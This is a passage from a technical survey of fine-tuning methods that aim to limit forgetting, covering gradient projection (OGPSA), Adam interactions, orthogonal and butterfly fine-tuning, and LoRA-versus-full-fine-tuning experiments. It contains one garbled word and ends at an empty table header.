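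The regression model shows why the threshold matters and how projection differs from a limit on rank. If K contains inputs from the base task, noise gives them some component in every direction, so the exact null space is empty and no training is possible. Averaged over the inputs, the eigenvalues are about a₀² inside the base subspace and σ₀² outside it. A threshold between these values blocks updates that act on the base subspace but allows those that act on the safety subspace. Projected training then converges to T₀ + T₁, which has almost no loss on either task, even if the base task's intrinsic dimension is 1.2. This result still depends on A1, because if the subspaces overlapped, the projection would block the part of the safety map that acts on the shared directions.

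### Projecting away from reference gradients

Sun and colleagues protect losses instead of layer outputs. Their method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), is the projection g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg) introduced earlier, with U built from the gradients of losses on small reference datasets. If gᵢ is the gradient for dataset i, a small step Δθ in the weights θ changes that loss by approximately

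gᵢ · Δθ

The loss therefore stays constant, to first order, if the step is perpendicular to gᵢ. Removing the part of g that lies in the span of the reference gradients meets this condition for every dataset.

OGPSA builds U with the Gram–Schmidt process, which subtracts from each reference gradient its components along the unit vectors already found and scales the remainder to length one. If almost nothing remains after the subtraction, OGPSA discards the gradient. Sun and colleagues rebuild U every 30 steps for SFT and every 5 steps for DPO.

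They prove that no permitted direction lowers the safety loss faster at the start of a step than −g̃, where g̃ is the part of the safety gradient g perpendicular to the protected span. Any permitted direction v is also perpendicular to that span, so its inner product with g equals its inner product with g̃. For a fixed length of v, that product is most negative when v points opposite to g̃.

Suppose the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the only reference direction is (1, 0). The projection removes the 3 and leaves (0, 4). Without projection, a step with learning rate η lowers the safety loss by about η(3² + 4²) = 25η. With projection, the reduction is about 16η, so 64% of the first-order safety gain remains. In general, the remaining share is ‖g̃‖²/‖g‖², which falls to zero when the safety gradient lies entirely within the protected span. In this example, a larger learning rate could make up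 for the lost gain. Lengthening the projected step to match the original one would bring the reduction to 20η, or 80%.

The same example shows that OGPSA can also remove a part of the update that would help the general ability. If (1, 0) is the gradient of the reference loss, the original step would have lowered that loss by 3η, improving both safety and the general ability. OGPSA still removes the shared part because it requires the reference loss to stay constant. A one-sided rule, which would just prevent the loss from rising, would remove that part only if the reference gradient were (−1, 0).

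In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues used two reference datasets, one with 200 examples of helpful answers and one with 200 examples of truthful answers, so OGPSA removes at most two directions from a space with billions of dimensions. This leaves safety training almost unconstrained, but it protects only two average losses. An average can stay constant while some answers improve and others get worse, and an ability that neither dataset covers may have no protection.

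### Old gradients and curved losses

Even perfect reference data would protect an ability only approximately. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the change in an old loss over a whole training run into four parts. The projection controls only one of them, the change that the stored reference gradient predicts. The other three come from differences between the reference data and the behaviour to be preserved, changes in the gradient since the last refresh, and the curvature of the loss within each step.

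Their counterexample has two weights and the old loss ½‖θ‖², whose gradient is θ itself. Training starts at θ = (1, 0), and every step after projection is (0, 0.1). Each step is perpendicular to the stored gradient (1, 0), so the predicted change in the old loss is always zero. But after ten steps, θ has reached (1, 1) and the old loss has doubled. If the method recomputed the gradient before every step, the steps would change direction as θ moved, and the loss would rise by only about 10%, due to curvature.

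Ma and colleagues show that, when the reference data match the old behaviour exactly, the rise is at most

½·β·r·(sum of squared step lengths)

where β limits the curvature and r is here the number of steps between refreshes. The counterexample reaches this limit. Taking twice as many steps of half the length halves the bound, so a low learning rate protects old abilities as well as frequent refreshing does. NSPO avoids the problem to the extent that its null space is exact, because it keeps the layer outputs themselves constant.

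### Optimizers that rescale the projected gradient

The derivations of NSPO and OGPSA assume that each training step follows the projected gradient. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which can give the step a component along a protected direction. Suppose the protected direction is (1, 2) and the projected gradient is (2, −1), which is perpendicular to it. Adam's first step has nearly the same size for every weight, so it is proportional to (1, −1), and its component along the protected direction is 32% of its length. Rescaling would do no harm in the earlier example with (0, 4), because the protected direction there involves only one weight.

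*Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) states that this rescaling causes only higher-order errors, but the leak in the example is proportional to the step length, so smaller steps do not reduce the fraction of the step that leaks. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reported catastrophic forgetting when agents learned a sequence of games with projected gradients and Adam. Its remedy is to compute an Adam step from the full gradient and then project that step. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) recommends the same order.

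Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also bypasses the projection. This hardly matters for NSPO, because with Niu and colleagues' settings (a learning rate of 0.000001 and a decay of 0.01), the usual form of weight decay would shrink the weights by only about 0.001% over 1,000 steps.

Adam can also undo a projection that removes only part of the gradient. If a method halves the gradient along a protected direction, Adam's estimate of the typical gradient size there eventually halves too. Adam divides the gradient by this estimate, so the step returns to its original size. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicted that halving the gradient would double the effective learning rate along the protected direction, and measured a factor of 2.14. NSPO and OGPSA remove the whole component, but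 Adam could amplify any residue left by an outdated or noisy reference direction in the same way.

Hu, Yu and colleagues' repair computes the step's direction from the projected gradient and its divisor from the original gradient. On a sequence of eight text domains, this lowered their forgetting score from 11.0 to 9.1, compared with 12.6 without any projection. When the domains overlapped more, the repair at a fixed strength caused more forgetting than unprotected training did, and it worked only when the strength adapted to the overlap.

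Projecting after Adam ensures that the step obeys the constraint, but Ma and colleagues found that this did not guarantee retention. They trained Mistral-7B with a form of LoRA to label sentiment with codes, then tested whether it could still reproduce 23 answers it had previously given correctly. They used a one-sided constraint from a single averaged reference gradient and recomputed it at every step. Over eight runs, the model kept 98% of the old answers when they applied the constraint before Adam, 7% when after Adam, and 5% without any constraint. On two further sets of 60 old answers each, the corresponding averages were 55%, 4% and 4%.

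Using a separate constraint for each category of old behaviour raised retention after Adam to 71% on the 23 answers and 24% on the larger sets. A single constraint on the average had evidently left much of the old behaviour unprotected, even though every step satisfied it.

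## How orthogonal and butterfly fine-tuning rotate weights

Orthogonal fine-tuning preserves the angles between a layer's neurons, which Qiu and colleagues expected to hold much of the network's knowledge. Because these angles are a property of the weights themselves, the method, unlike projected updates, doesn't need examples of the abilities it should protect. Later methods apply the same idea to preference training (RoPO) or to concept erasure in image models.

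### Hyperspherical energy

If ŵᵢ = wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖ is neuron i scaled to length one, the hyperspherical energy of a layer is

HE = Σ 1/‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖, summed over all i ≠ j

After scaling to unit length, two neurons at an angle θ lie 2 sin(θ/2) apart. A layer with only these two has an energy of 1/sin(θ/2), because the sum counts the pair twice. At 90 degrees, the energy is 1.41.

A shared orthogonal matrix Q cannot change this energy. Qwᵢ has the same length as wᵢ, so the scaled neuron becomes Qŵᵢ, and

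‖Qŵᵢ − Qŵⱼ‖ = ‖Q(ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ)‖ = ‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖

Every term of the sum therefore stays the same. The proof works only if all neurons share one Q, because rotating each neuron separately could change the angles between them.

The energy is a single number, so a layer with many neurons can have the same energy in very different arrangements. A shared rotation preserves much more than the energy, since it keeps every neuron's length and every angle between neurons. But preserving the singular values does not even guarantee the same energy. In the earlier two-by-two example, rotating the output brought the neurons closer together and raised the energy from 1.41 to 1.63.

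### From the Cayley transform to a rotation

If gradient descent changed the entries of Q directly, Q would soon stop being orthogonal. OFT instead trains a skew-symmetric matrix S, which satisfies Sᵀ = −S, and computes Q from it with the Cayley transform:

Q = (I + S)(I − S)⁻¹

Any skew-symmetric S gives an orthogonal Q. The transpose of Q is (I + S)⁻¹(I − S), and because I + S and I − S commute, the factors in QᵀQ cancel to leave the identity. Training starts at S = 0, where Q = I and the model is unchanged.

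In two dimensions, S has one free entry t, and Q rotates by an angle of 2 arctan t. A 10-degree rotation needs t = 0.087, while a half-turn would need an infinite t. The Cayley transform therefore cannot produce a rotation that exactly reverses some direction, though it can get arbitrarily close. It also cannot produce reflections, but Qiu and colleagues found that this did no harm in practice.

For a layer with inputs of width d, S has d(d − 1)/2 free entries, or 523,776 for a width of 1,024. To reduce this, OFT divides the coordinates into blocks of size b and gives each block its own b × b rotation. That leaves d(b − 1)/2 trainable parameters, or 15,872 with blocks of 32, but coordinates in different blocks never mix. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-Efficient Orthogonal Finetuning via Butterfly Factorization*, object that grouping coordinates by their index makes no sense.

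Orthogonality does not limit how far the neurons turn. A constrained variant, COFT, therefore also requires

‖Q − I‖ ≤ ε

For small S, Q is approximately I + 2S, so Qiu and colleagues enforce the limit by capping the size of S during training. The cap limits changes to the layer's output more tightly than orthogonality alone does. If each row of W₀ holds one neuron's weights, the output for an input x changes by W₀(Qᵀ − I)x. The length of this change is at most ‖W₀‖·‖Q − I‖ times the length of x, where ‖·‖ denotes a matrix's largest singular value.

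### The original evidence from image generation

To show that directions matter, Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to compress and reconstruct pictures of flowers. At test time, they replaced each neuron's response with the cosine of the angle between the neuron and its input, and the reconstructions were still almost perfect. Using only the magnitudes gave no useful picture. The experiment suggests that each neuron's direction relative to its input matters, but it did not test the angles between neurons, which OFT preserves.

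The main experiments fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5. In subject-driven generation, the model trains on a few pictures of one subject, such as a particular cat, and must then draw it in new settings. In controllable generation, the model must follow an extra input, such as facial landmarks or a segmentation map, which marks where each kind of object belongs. The other baselines were DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model freely, and ControlNet, which adds a trainable network for the extra input.

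| Measure | Other baseline | LoRA | OFT | COFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the subject (DINO, higher is better) | 0.614 (DreamBooth) | 0.613 | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Match with the prompt (CLIP-T, higher is better) | 0.239 (DreamBooth) | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.235 |
| Match with the segmentation map (mIoU in %, higher is better) | 20.88 (ControlNet) | 22.98 | 27.06 | 26.92 |
| Facial landmark error (lower is better) | 7.61 (ControlNet) | 7.68 | 7.07 | 6.92 |

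The gains in controllable generation are substantial, and OFT also learned faster. On the landmark task, it needed 8 passes over the data to reach the error that LoRA reached after 20. But all four measures show how well the model learned the new task, and there is less evidence that OFT protects older abilities. In a subject-driven example, DreamBooth produced collapsed images after 2,000 training steps, while OFT still generated the right cat in the requested yellow shirt.

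Bini, Roth and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *ETHER* and did not find OFT's small advantage over LoRA in subject-driven generation. Their LoRA model scored 0.660 for similarity to the subject and their OFT model scored 0.652, although OFT had 11.6 million trainable parameters and LoRA had 0.8 million.

### Butterfly factors

BOFT mixes all coordinates without training S as a dense matrix. Liu and colleagues arrange the method's sparse factors in a pattern borrowed from the fast Fourier transform. When the block size is two, each factor divides the coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by its own angle.

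With four coordinates, one factor rotates the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the next rotates (1, 3) and (2, 4). After the first factor, coordinates 1 and 2 depend on inputs 1 and 2, and coordinates 3 and 4 depend on inputs 3 and 4. The next factor combines coordinates across these pairs, so every coordinate now depends on all four inputs. Each further factor doubles the number of inputs that a coordinate depends on, so ten factors are enough for a width of 1,024. The product of the factors is orthogonal.

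Each of the ten factors has 512 pairs with one angle per pair, which makes 5,120 trainable numbers. The formula that Liu and colleagues give for BOFT's "effective trainable parameters" agrees:

½(b − 1)dm = ½ · 1 · 1,024 · 10 = 5,120

where m is the number of factors. This convention counts only the free entries of each skew-symmetric block. Software that trains a full b × b matrix for each block and then makes it skew-symmetric has to store 20,480 numbers instead. Published counts seem to follow both conventions. For OFT with four blocks on Stable Diffusion, Bini and colleagues list 11.6 million parameters and *HOFT* lists 23.3 million, which is the ratio the two conventions predict for large blocks.

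The 5,120 angles mix all the coordinates but cannot produce every rotation, because they cover only a small part of a set that has 523,776 dimensions. Liu and colleagues state a theorem that covering the whole set can take d − 1 pairs of complete butterfly matrices, or 1,023 pairs at this width.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods at similar parameter counts on the facial landmark task. With about 2.6 million trainable parameters, LoRA and OFT both had an error of 8.88, while BOFT had 8.07. With about 20 million, the errors were 8.04 for LoRA, 6.41 for OFT and 5.67 for BOFT. Both rotation methods clearly beat LoRA at the larger budget, but only BOFT beat it at the smaller one.

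Their language experiments are weaker evidence for mixing. After instruction training on Llama-2-7B, BOFT scored 47.9 on MMLU, OFT 47.5 and LoRA 47.0. But this version of BOFT used only two factors, whose product still keeps blocks of 16 coordinates separate. OFT with blocks of 16 can produce every rotation that this BOFT can, so the 0.4-point difference cannot come from a wider range of rotations.

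### Householder reflections and Givens rotations

A Householder reflection reverses the component of a vector along one direction and leaves the rest alone. If u is a vector of length one, the reflection is

H = I − 2uuᵀ

A reflection H is specified by the d entries of a vector u, and a product of at most d reflections can produce any orthogonal matrix. Bini and colleagues' method, ETHER, uses a single reflection for each weight matrix or block. The Frobenius norm of H − I is always 2, so training can change the direction of the reflection but not its size. This keeps the weights from drifting far, but the model never starts from its original weights. In subject-driven generation, the fixed change was too large, and similarity to the subject was only 0.567.

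Bini and colleagues therefore also tested ETHER+, which replaces H with

H⁺ = I − uuᵀ + vvᵀ

and applies one such matrix on each side of the weights. H⁺ equals I when u = v, so the change can be as small as the task requires. They show that the distance from I never exceeds 2, and a direct calculation lowers this limit to √2. H⁺ is generally not orthogonal.

HOFT multiplies the weights by a product of reflections on each side. The reflections start in identical pairs that cancel, so training begins with the original model. *HOFT* states that the method preserves hyperspherical energy but proves only that the singular values stay the same. One of the two rotations mixes neurons, like the output rotation in the two-by-two example, and can change the angles between them.

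A Givens rotation turns the plane of two coordinate axes by one angle. In *Parameter Efficient Quasi-Orthogonal Fine-Tuning via Givens Rotation*, Ma, Chu and colleagues (2024) prove that d − 1 of these rotations can carry any vector to any other vector of the same length. Many of the rotations act on separate coordinates and can run at the same time, so a width of 1,024 takes ten steps. They conclude from the theorem that d − 1 angles can express every rotation, but this does not follow, because the theorem is about moving one vector, and a rotation of the whole space has to place d perpendicular vectors at once. Even in three dimensions, a general rotation has three degrees of freedom, so two angles are not enough.

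The following table gives the counts for a weight matrix of 1,024 by 1,024.

| Construction | Trainable numbers | Matrices it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Dense Cayley transform | 523,776 | every rotation that does not exactly reverse a direction |
| Block-diagonal OFT, blocks of 32 | 15,872 | separate rotations of 32 groups of coordinates |
| BOFT, ten factors with blocks of two | 5,120 | a small set of rotations that mix all coordinates |
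| HOFT, one reflection on each side | 2,048 | a reflection of the input and one of the output |
| LoRA, rank one | 2,048 | updates of rank one (not rotations) |
| One Householder reflection | 1,024 | reflections across a single hyperplane |
| Givens rotations | 1,023 | a smaller set of rotations |

Ma, Chu and colleagues also argue that strict orthogonality is too rigid, because a new task may require small changes in the relations between concepts. They prefer a version that lets lengths and angles vary, with a penalty that keeps the matrix close to orthogonal.

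### Cheaper implementations

The original OFT first multiplies Q into the weight matrix and then applies the result to the input. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable*, reverse the order. Their version, OFTv2, rotates the input and then applies the frozen weights:

(W₀Qᵀ)x = W₀(Qᵀx)

The output is the same, but the computer never has to multiply two large matrices. OFTv2 also avoids the matrix inverse in the Cayley transform. It uses an approximation that *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (2025) describes,

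(I − S)⁻¹ ≈ I + S + S² + … + Sᵏ

which becomes exact as k grows if the largest singular value of S is below one. As *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* notes, training satisfies this condition at the start, when S = 0.

*Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* introduces OFTv2 and reports that it uses a third of the original OFT's memory. The paper gives the speedup as tenfold in its abstract but threefold in its results. LoRA was still faster at full precision, training Llama-2-7B on a mathematics dataset in 12 minutes and 10 seconds, compared with 15 minutes and 10 seconds for OFTv2. On models compressed to four bits per weight, OFTv2 was slightly faster than LoRA.

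HOFT saves time by computing a whole chain of reflections at once. In one experiment, training took 4.3 hours with HOFT, compared with 2.9 with LoRA, 7.4 with OFT and 35.8 with an older method that applies its reflections one after another. HOFT's formula for the chain contains the inverse of a small matrix, which it replaces with the first two terms of a series. The result is exact for up to two reflections and approximate for longer chains.

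OFTv2 and longer HOFT chains are therefore only nearly orthogonal. In *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the largest singular value of QᵀQ − I, which is zero for an exactly orthogonal matrix. Across 5,184 blocks trained with OFTv2, this value ranged from 0.00000013 to 0.014. A matrix with a value of 0.01 can lengthen a vector by at most half a percent.

Their own method, RTOFT, multiplies the weights by I + S, which takes even less compute. When the largest singular value of S reaches 0.1, RTOFT replaces I + S with the nearest orthogonal matrix, merges that into the weights and resets S to zero. On a set of language-understanding tasks, RTOFT took 0.97 times as long to train as LoRA, compared with 1.10 times for OFTv2 and 1.58 times for BOFT. Training time is therefore no longer a strong reason to prefer LoRA over rotations.

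### Whether preserved geometry preserves knowledge

The matrix −I is orthogonal, and at an even width such as 1,024 it is a rotation that makes a half-turn in each of 512 separate planes. Multiplying a layer's weights by −I preserves the length of every neuron, the angles between neurons, the singular values and the hyperspherical energy, but the layer then outputs −W₀x instead of W₀x for every input. Unless the next layer compensates, the network loses whatever it computed from those outputs. The Cayley transform cannot produce −I exactly, but with t = 100 in each plane it turns every neuron by 178.9 degrees.

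A rotation's effect on an ability depends on its size and direction. Small rotations change outputs only slightly, within the bound given for COFT. A large rotation can also be harmless if its plane is perpendicular to every input the ability uses, because it then leaves those inputs unchanged, but OFT does not search for such planes.

An ability can also survive a change in the geometry. Suppose safety training in the two-by-two example adds (1, 0) to the output for the harmful input s. The neurons change from (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (2, 1) and (0, 1), so the angle between them falls to 63 degrees and the energy rises from 1.41 to 1.90. The output for the capability input k is still exactly (2, 0).

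Experiments on language models confirm that keeping the geometry nearly constant does not prevent forgetting. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics or medicine, then tested instruction following, factual knowledge and general reasoning. After OFT training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on these tests fell by 2.6 points with blocks of 32 and by 11 points with blocks of 64. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost 12 to 19 points, depending on the block size and subject.

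Zhao and colleagues got an even more direct result on the same benchmark. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with I + S and never restored orthogonality, the general score fell by 13.35 points. Replacing each trained matrix with the nearest orthogonal one afterward gave the weights back their original singular values and neuron angles, but recovered only 0.24 points.

Restoring orthogonality during training worked much better. When Zhao and colleagues did so once per pass over the data, the model lost only 2.53 points. The constraint seems to help by changing how training proceeds rather than by giving the final weights the right geometry. But each restoration also resets S and gives training a new starting point, so orthogonality may not account for the whole difference.

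Bini and colleagues tested strict orthogonality on the image tasks for which Qiu and colleagues had developed OFT. They compared OFT with a version that had the same block structure and starting point but no orthogonality constraint on the blocks during training.

| Measure | OFT | Unconstrained twin |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the subject (DINO, higher is better) | 0.652 | 0.648 |
| Match with the segmentation map (mIoU in %, higher is better) | 24.5 | 24.3 |
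| Distance from real images (FID, lower is better) | 31.1 | 29.9 |

OFT and its twin performed about equally well, although the twin's hyperspherical energy changed during training and OFT's did not. ETHER+ changed the energy even more, yet it reached an mIoU of 27.3 with 0.4 million trainable parameters, while OFT used 13.2 million. It also worked over a much wider range of learning rates. Bini and colleagues conclude that the distance from the identity matters more than hyperspherical energy.

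These results conflict with an earlier test by Qiu and colleagues, in which OFT without the orthogonality constraint produced no realistic images after 20 passes over the data. The learning rate may explain the conflict, since Bini and colleagues saw differences between OFT and its unconstrained version only at high learning rates, where both performed poorly. Zhao and colleagues also found a benefit from orthogonality on the segmentation task, where restoring it once per pass raised the mIoU from 26.32 to 29.45. Their version without restoration still required S to be skew-symmetric, so it differed from the unconstrained version.

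The ablation by Bini and colleagues measured how well the models learned image tasks, not how much they forgot, so it is limited evidence about capability loss. Zhao and colleagues measured forgetting in their retention experiment and found that orthogonality during training made a difference of more than ten points. To find out whether the angles or the distance from the identity caused this difference, researchers would need to compare orthogonal and non-orthogonal updates that move equally far from the original weights.

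## Experiments on forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning

Safety training can lower a benchmark score just by making the model refuse questions. Training on programming or mathematics doesn't teach a model to refuse, so a lower score on unrelated tests is better evidence of forgetting. Most experiments on this kind of training compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, and a few recent ones also include rotations.

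### LoRA on code and mathematics

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched for a good learning rate for each method separately. They tested continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages, and instruction tuning with up to 16 passes over a set of programming or mathematics questions with answers.

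The experiments measured learning with HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for grade-school mathematics. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science: HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. These tests are scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options, not by reading a written answer, so refusals and format errors cannot lower the score.

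| Training | Best target score, full | Best target score, LoRA | Retained score, full | Retained score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.263 | 0.224 | 0.545 | 0.617 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.293 | 0.203 | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 0.642 | 0.634 | 0.559 | 0.567 |

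LoRA has rank 256 in the table unless noted otherwise, and the target and retained scores can come from different stages of training. LoRA preserved much more of the old ability than full fine-tuning did after training on code, where full fine-tuning did the most damage. After training on mathematics, the difference at rank 256 was less than one point.

Forgetting usually increased with LoRA rank and training length. This fits Xue and Mirzasoleiman's regression model, in which a low rank mainly protects against training for too long. Safety fine-tuning runs are often much shorter than the runs in these experiments, so LoRA may have less forgetting to prevent.

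Biderman and colleagues also tried two common ways of restraining full fine-tuning on the programming questions: weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Models trained with either method forgot about as much as those trained with ordinary full fine-tuning. Models trained with LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as the restrained models and forgot less.

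In continued pretraining on code, full fine-tuning produced high-rank weight updates. Capturing 90% of the variance of ΔW took a rank 10 to 100 times higher than is typical for LoRA. This does not show that the task needs such a high rank, because nothing in full fine-tuning favors a low-rank solution even if one exists.

### Whether LoRA forgets less because it learns less

LoRA could retain more simply because it learns less. This could explain the difference between 0.509 and 0.414, since after four passes over the programming questions, the rank-64 model scored 0.417 on HumanEval, compared with 0.497 for full fine-tuning.

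To test whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less, Biderman and colleagues plotted learning against forgetting for every length of training. In instruction tuning on code, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less. In instruction tuning on mathematics, full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off. In continued pretraining on mathematics, the two curves roughly overlapped until full fine-tuning scored higher on GSM8K without forgetting more. Learning less therefore doesn't explain LoRA's reduced forgetting on code, but it may well explain the results for mathematics.

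Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, used both methods to train RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six text-classification tasks. LoRA reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning. They then tested how well each model still predicted hidden words in a sample of its original training text, and found that full fine-tuning had caused more forgetting on every task.

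Other experiments in which both methods taught the model about the same amount found no such advantage. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on new knowledge with plain gradient descent, using the same learning rate for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at rank 16. The model learned almost the same number of new answers with each method. On MMLU, it lost 21.4% of its previously correct answers with full fine-tuning and 20.1% with LoRA. On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, it lost 46.5% with full fine-tuning and 50.4% with LoRA.

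*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model on clinical guidelines and found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. The gap was largest on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where the LoRA models lost 11.1 points with the smaller training set and 14.1 points with the larger one.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, provided that it had enough capacity for the data and was applied to all layers. The experiments covered ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with a separate learning-rate search for each condition. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses one rate for both can easily put one of them at a disadvantage.

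In reinforcement learning, rank-1 LoRA was enough to match full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines expl有 this by comparing the amount of information in the training signal with the number of trainable parameters. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provides at most 320,000 bits if each attempt is marked right or wrong, while rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters. The experiments measured loss and reward but not forgetting. The results suggest that researchers could train LoRA and full fine-tuning to the same performance on a typical safety dataset and then compare what each model retains.

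### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues also looked for a difference in the trained weights. They computed the singular vectors of each matrix before and after fine-tuning and called a new singular vector y an intruder dimension if

cos(y, xᵢ) < ε for every original singular vector xᵢ

where ε is a threshold they chose. This cannot happen in two dimensions unless ε is large, because any vector has a cosine of at least 0.71, ignoring sign, with one of two perpendicular directions. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector that leans equally towards all the original directions has a cosine of only 1/64, or 0.016, with each.

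Among the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix, LoRA produced many intruder dimensions and full fine-tuning produced almost none. In Llama-2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to 256, but they did not appear in a mathematics model trained at rank 2,048. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing directions slightly, whereas low-rank LoRA added strong new ones.

To test whether these new directions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest one in each matrix by multiplying its singular value by a factor below one. For Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics at rank 256, a factor of 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Shrinking an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse.

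This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the intruders. An intruder comes largely from the update, so shrinking it moves the weights back towards W₀, while shrinking an original direction moves them further away. A stricter control would shrink another part of the update by the same amount. Intruders cannot explain why full fine-tuning forgets more than LoRA, since fully fine-tuned models have hardly any. They are more useful for explaining why some LoRA runs forget more than others.

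When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa with rank-8 LoRA at several learning rates, the higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting but no better accuracy. At the highest rates, the LoRA models forgot more than the fully fine-tuned baseline. A fixed α of 8 also led to more forgetting than α = 2r, although both reached similar accuracy on the new task.

Repeated training can reverse LoRA's advantage as well. The same group trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging the LoRA update into the weights after each one. Intruders accumulated, and the LoRA models lost performance on earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model, especially at low ranks. In *GeRe* (2025), by contrast, LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning over 15 tasks. But its LoRA runs trained only 0.042% of the weights, in two matrices per attention layer, so the updates had far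 less capacity to cause forgetting.

### The size of the update

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, start from the observation that plain LoRA still forgets a good deal. Their method, LaLoRA, adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is a LoRA weight, θᵢ⁰ is its starting value, and λ now sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the squared gradient of the model's loss on examples of the old abilities, which estimates how sharply that loss would rise if the weight moved. The penalty is therefore larger for changes to weights that matter more to the old abilities. Because B starts at zero, a small change to A does not affect the output at that point, so this version of the penalty applies only to B.

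They trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K at rank 16 and measured retention on the same three tests that Biderman and colleagues used. For comparison, they tried an L² penalty, which sets every Fᵢ to one, and MiLoRA, which starts training from the weakest singular directions of W₀. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Retained accuracy (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
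| MiLoRA | 62.3 | 24.2 |
| L² penalty, weak | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| L² penalty, strong | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| LaLoRA, weak | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| LaLoRA, strong | 64.9 | 24.0 |

With a strong penalty, LaLoRA retained four points more than plain LoRA and scored 0.8 points lower on GSM8K, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The weak L² penalty retained 2.4 points more than plain LoRA with no loss on GSM8K, so more than half of LaLoRA's gain did not depend on knowing which weights mattered. The sensitivity estimates helped mainly at high penalty strength, where the L² penalty prevented much of the learning.

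Sliwa and colleagues estimated the sensitivities from the same three datasets they used to test forgetting, which favours LaLoRA. Its advantage did not depend entirely on this overlap, because estimates from WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone still reduced forgetting on all three.

A theoretical result also suggests that forgetting depends on the size of the update. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2026) treats the tokens of a text as particles that move as they pass through the layers of a network. In its simplified model, every layer has the same single attention head, which pulls the tokens into clusters. The paper defines forgetting as movement of these clusters caused by a LoRA update.

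They first suppose that each of L layers receives an independent random update of size η. Each layer moves a token by only 1/L of its update, and random movements partly cancel, so the total displacement is about

√L · η/L = η/√L

The clusters therefore stay in place if η is much smaller than √L and shift noticeably once η is comparable to √L. The update's rank matters only insofar as it changes the update's overall size. If every layer instead receives the same update, the effect of even a small one can build up with depth. Under certain conditions, the tokens follow their original paths through the early layers and leave them after a critical depth.

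Experiments on Qwen3-0.6B partly support this. When Koubbi and colleagues added random matrices of rank 4 to 256 to the weights, the loss on ordinary text depended on the Frobenius norm of the added matrix but not on its rank. With trained LoRA updates, both the norm and the rank mattered. Low-rank updates in particular lined up with the original matrix's strongest input direction more than random ones would. During training, the first layer whose representations differed from the original ones by more than 20% moved from about layer 28 to layer 16.

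The size of a weight update therefore predicts forgetting best among updates that point in similar directions. Mou and colleagues' safety experiments showed that size predicts forgetting poorly across training methods.

Shrinking the finished update from a single training run can greatly reduce forgetting. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang and colleagues scaled down the rotations that OFT had learned from mathematics data on Qwen2.5-7B. At a scaling factor of 0.4, the general score rose from 44.37 to 47.53, slightly above the model's 46.97 before fine-tuning, and the mathematics score rose from 46.93 to 48.10. The full rotation was therefore larger than either set of abilities required. They found that full fine-tuning and LoRA also produced updates that were too large.

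### OFT compared with LoRA

Two studies from 2026 compare OFT and LoRA directly on retained ability, with conflicting results. *PEFT-Arena*, co-written by developers of OFT, favours OFT. The table shows the change, in points, in the training-subject score and the general score for versions with similar numbers of trainable parameters.

| Model and subject | OFT: subject | OFT: general | LoRA: subject | LoRA: general |
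|---|---|---|---|---|
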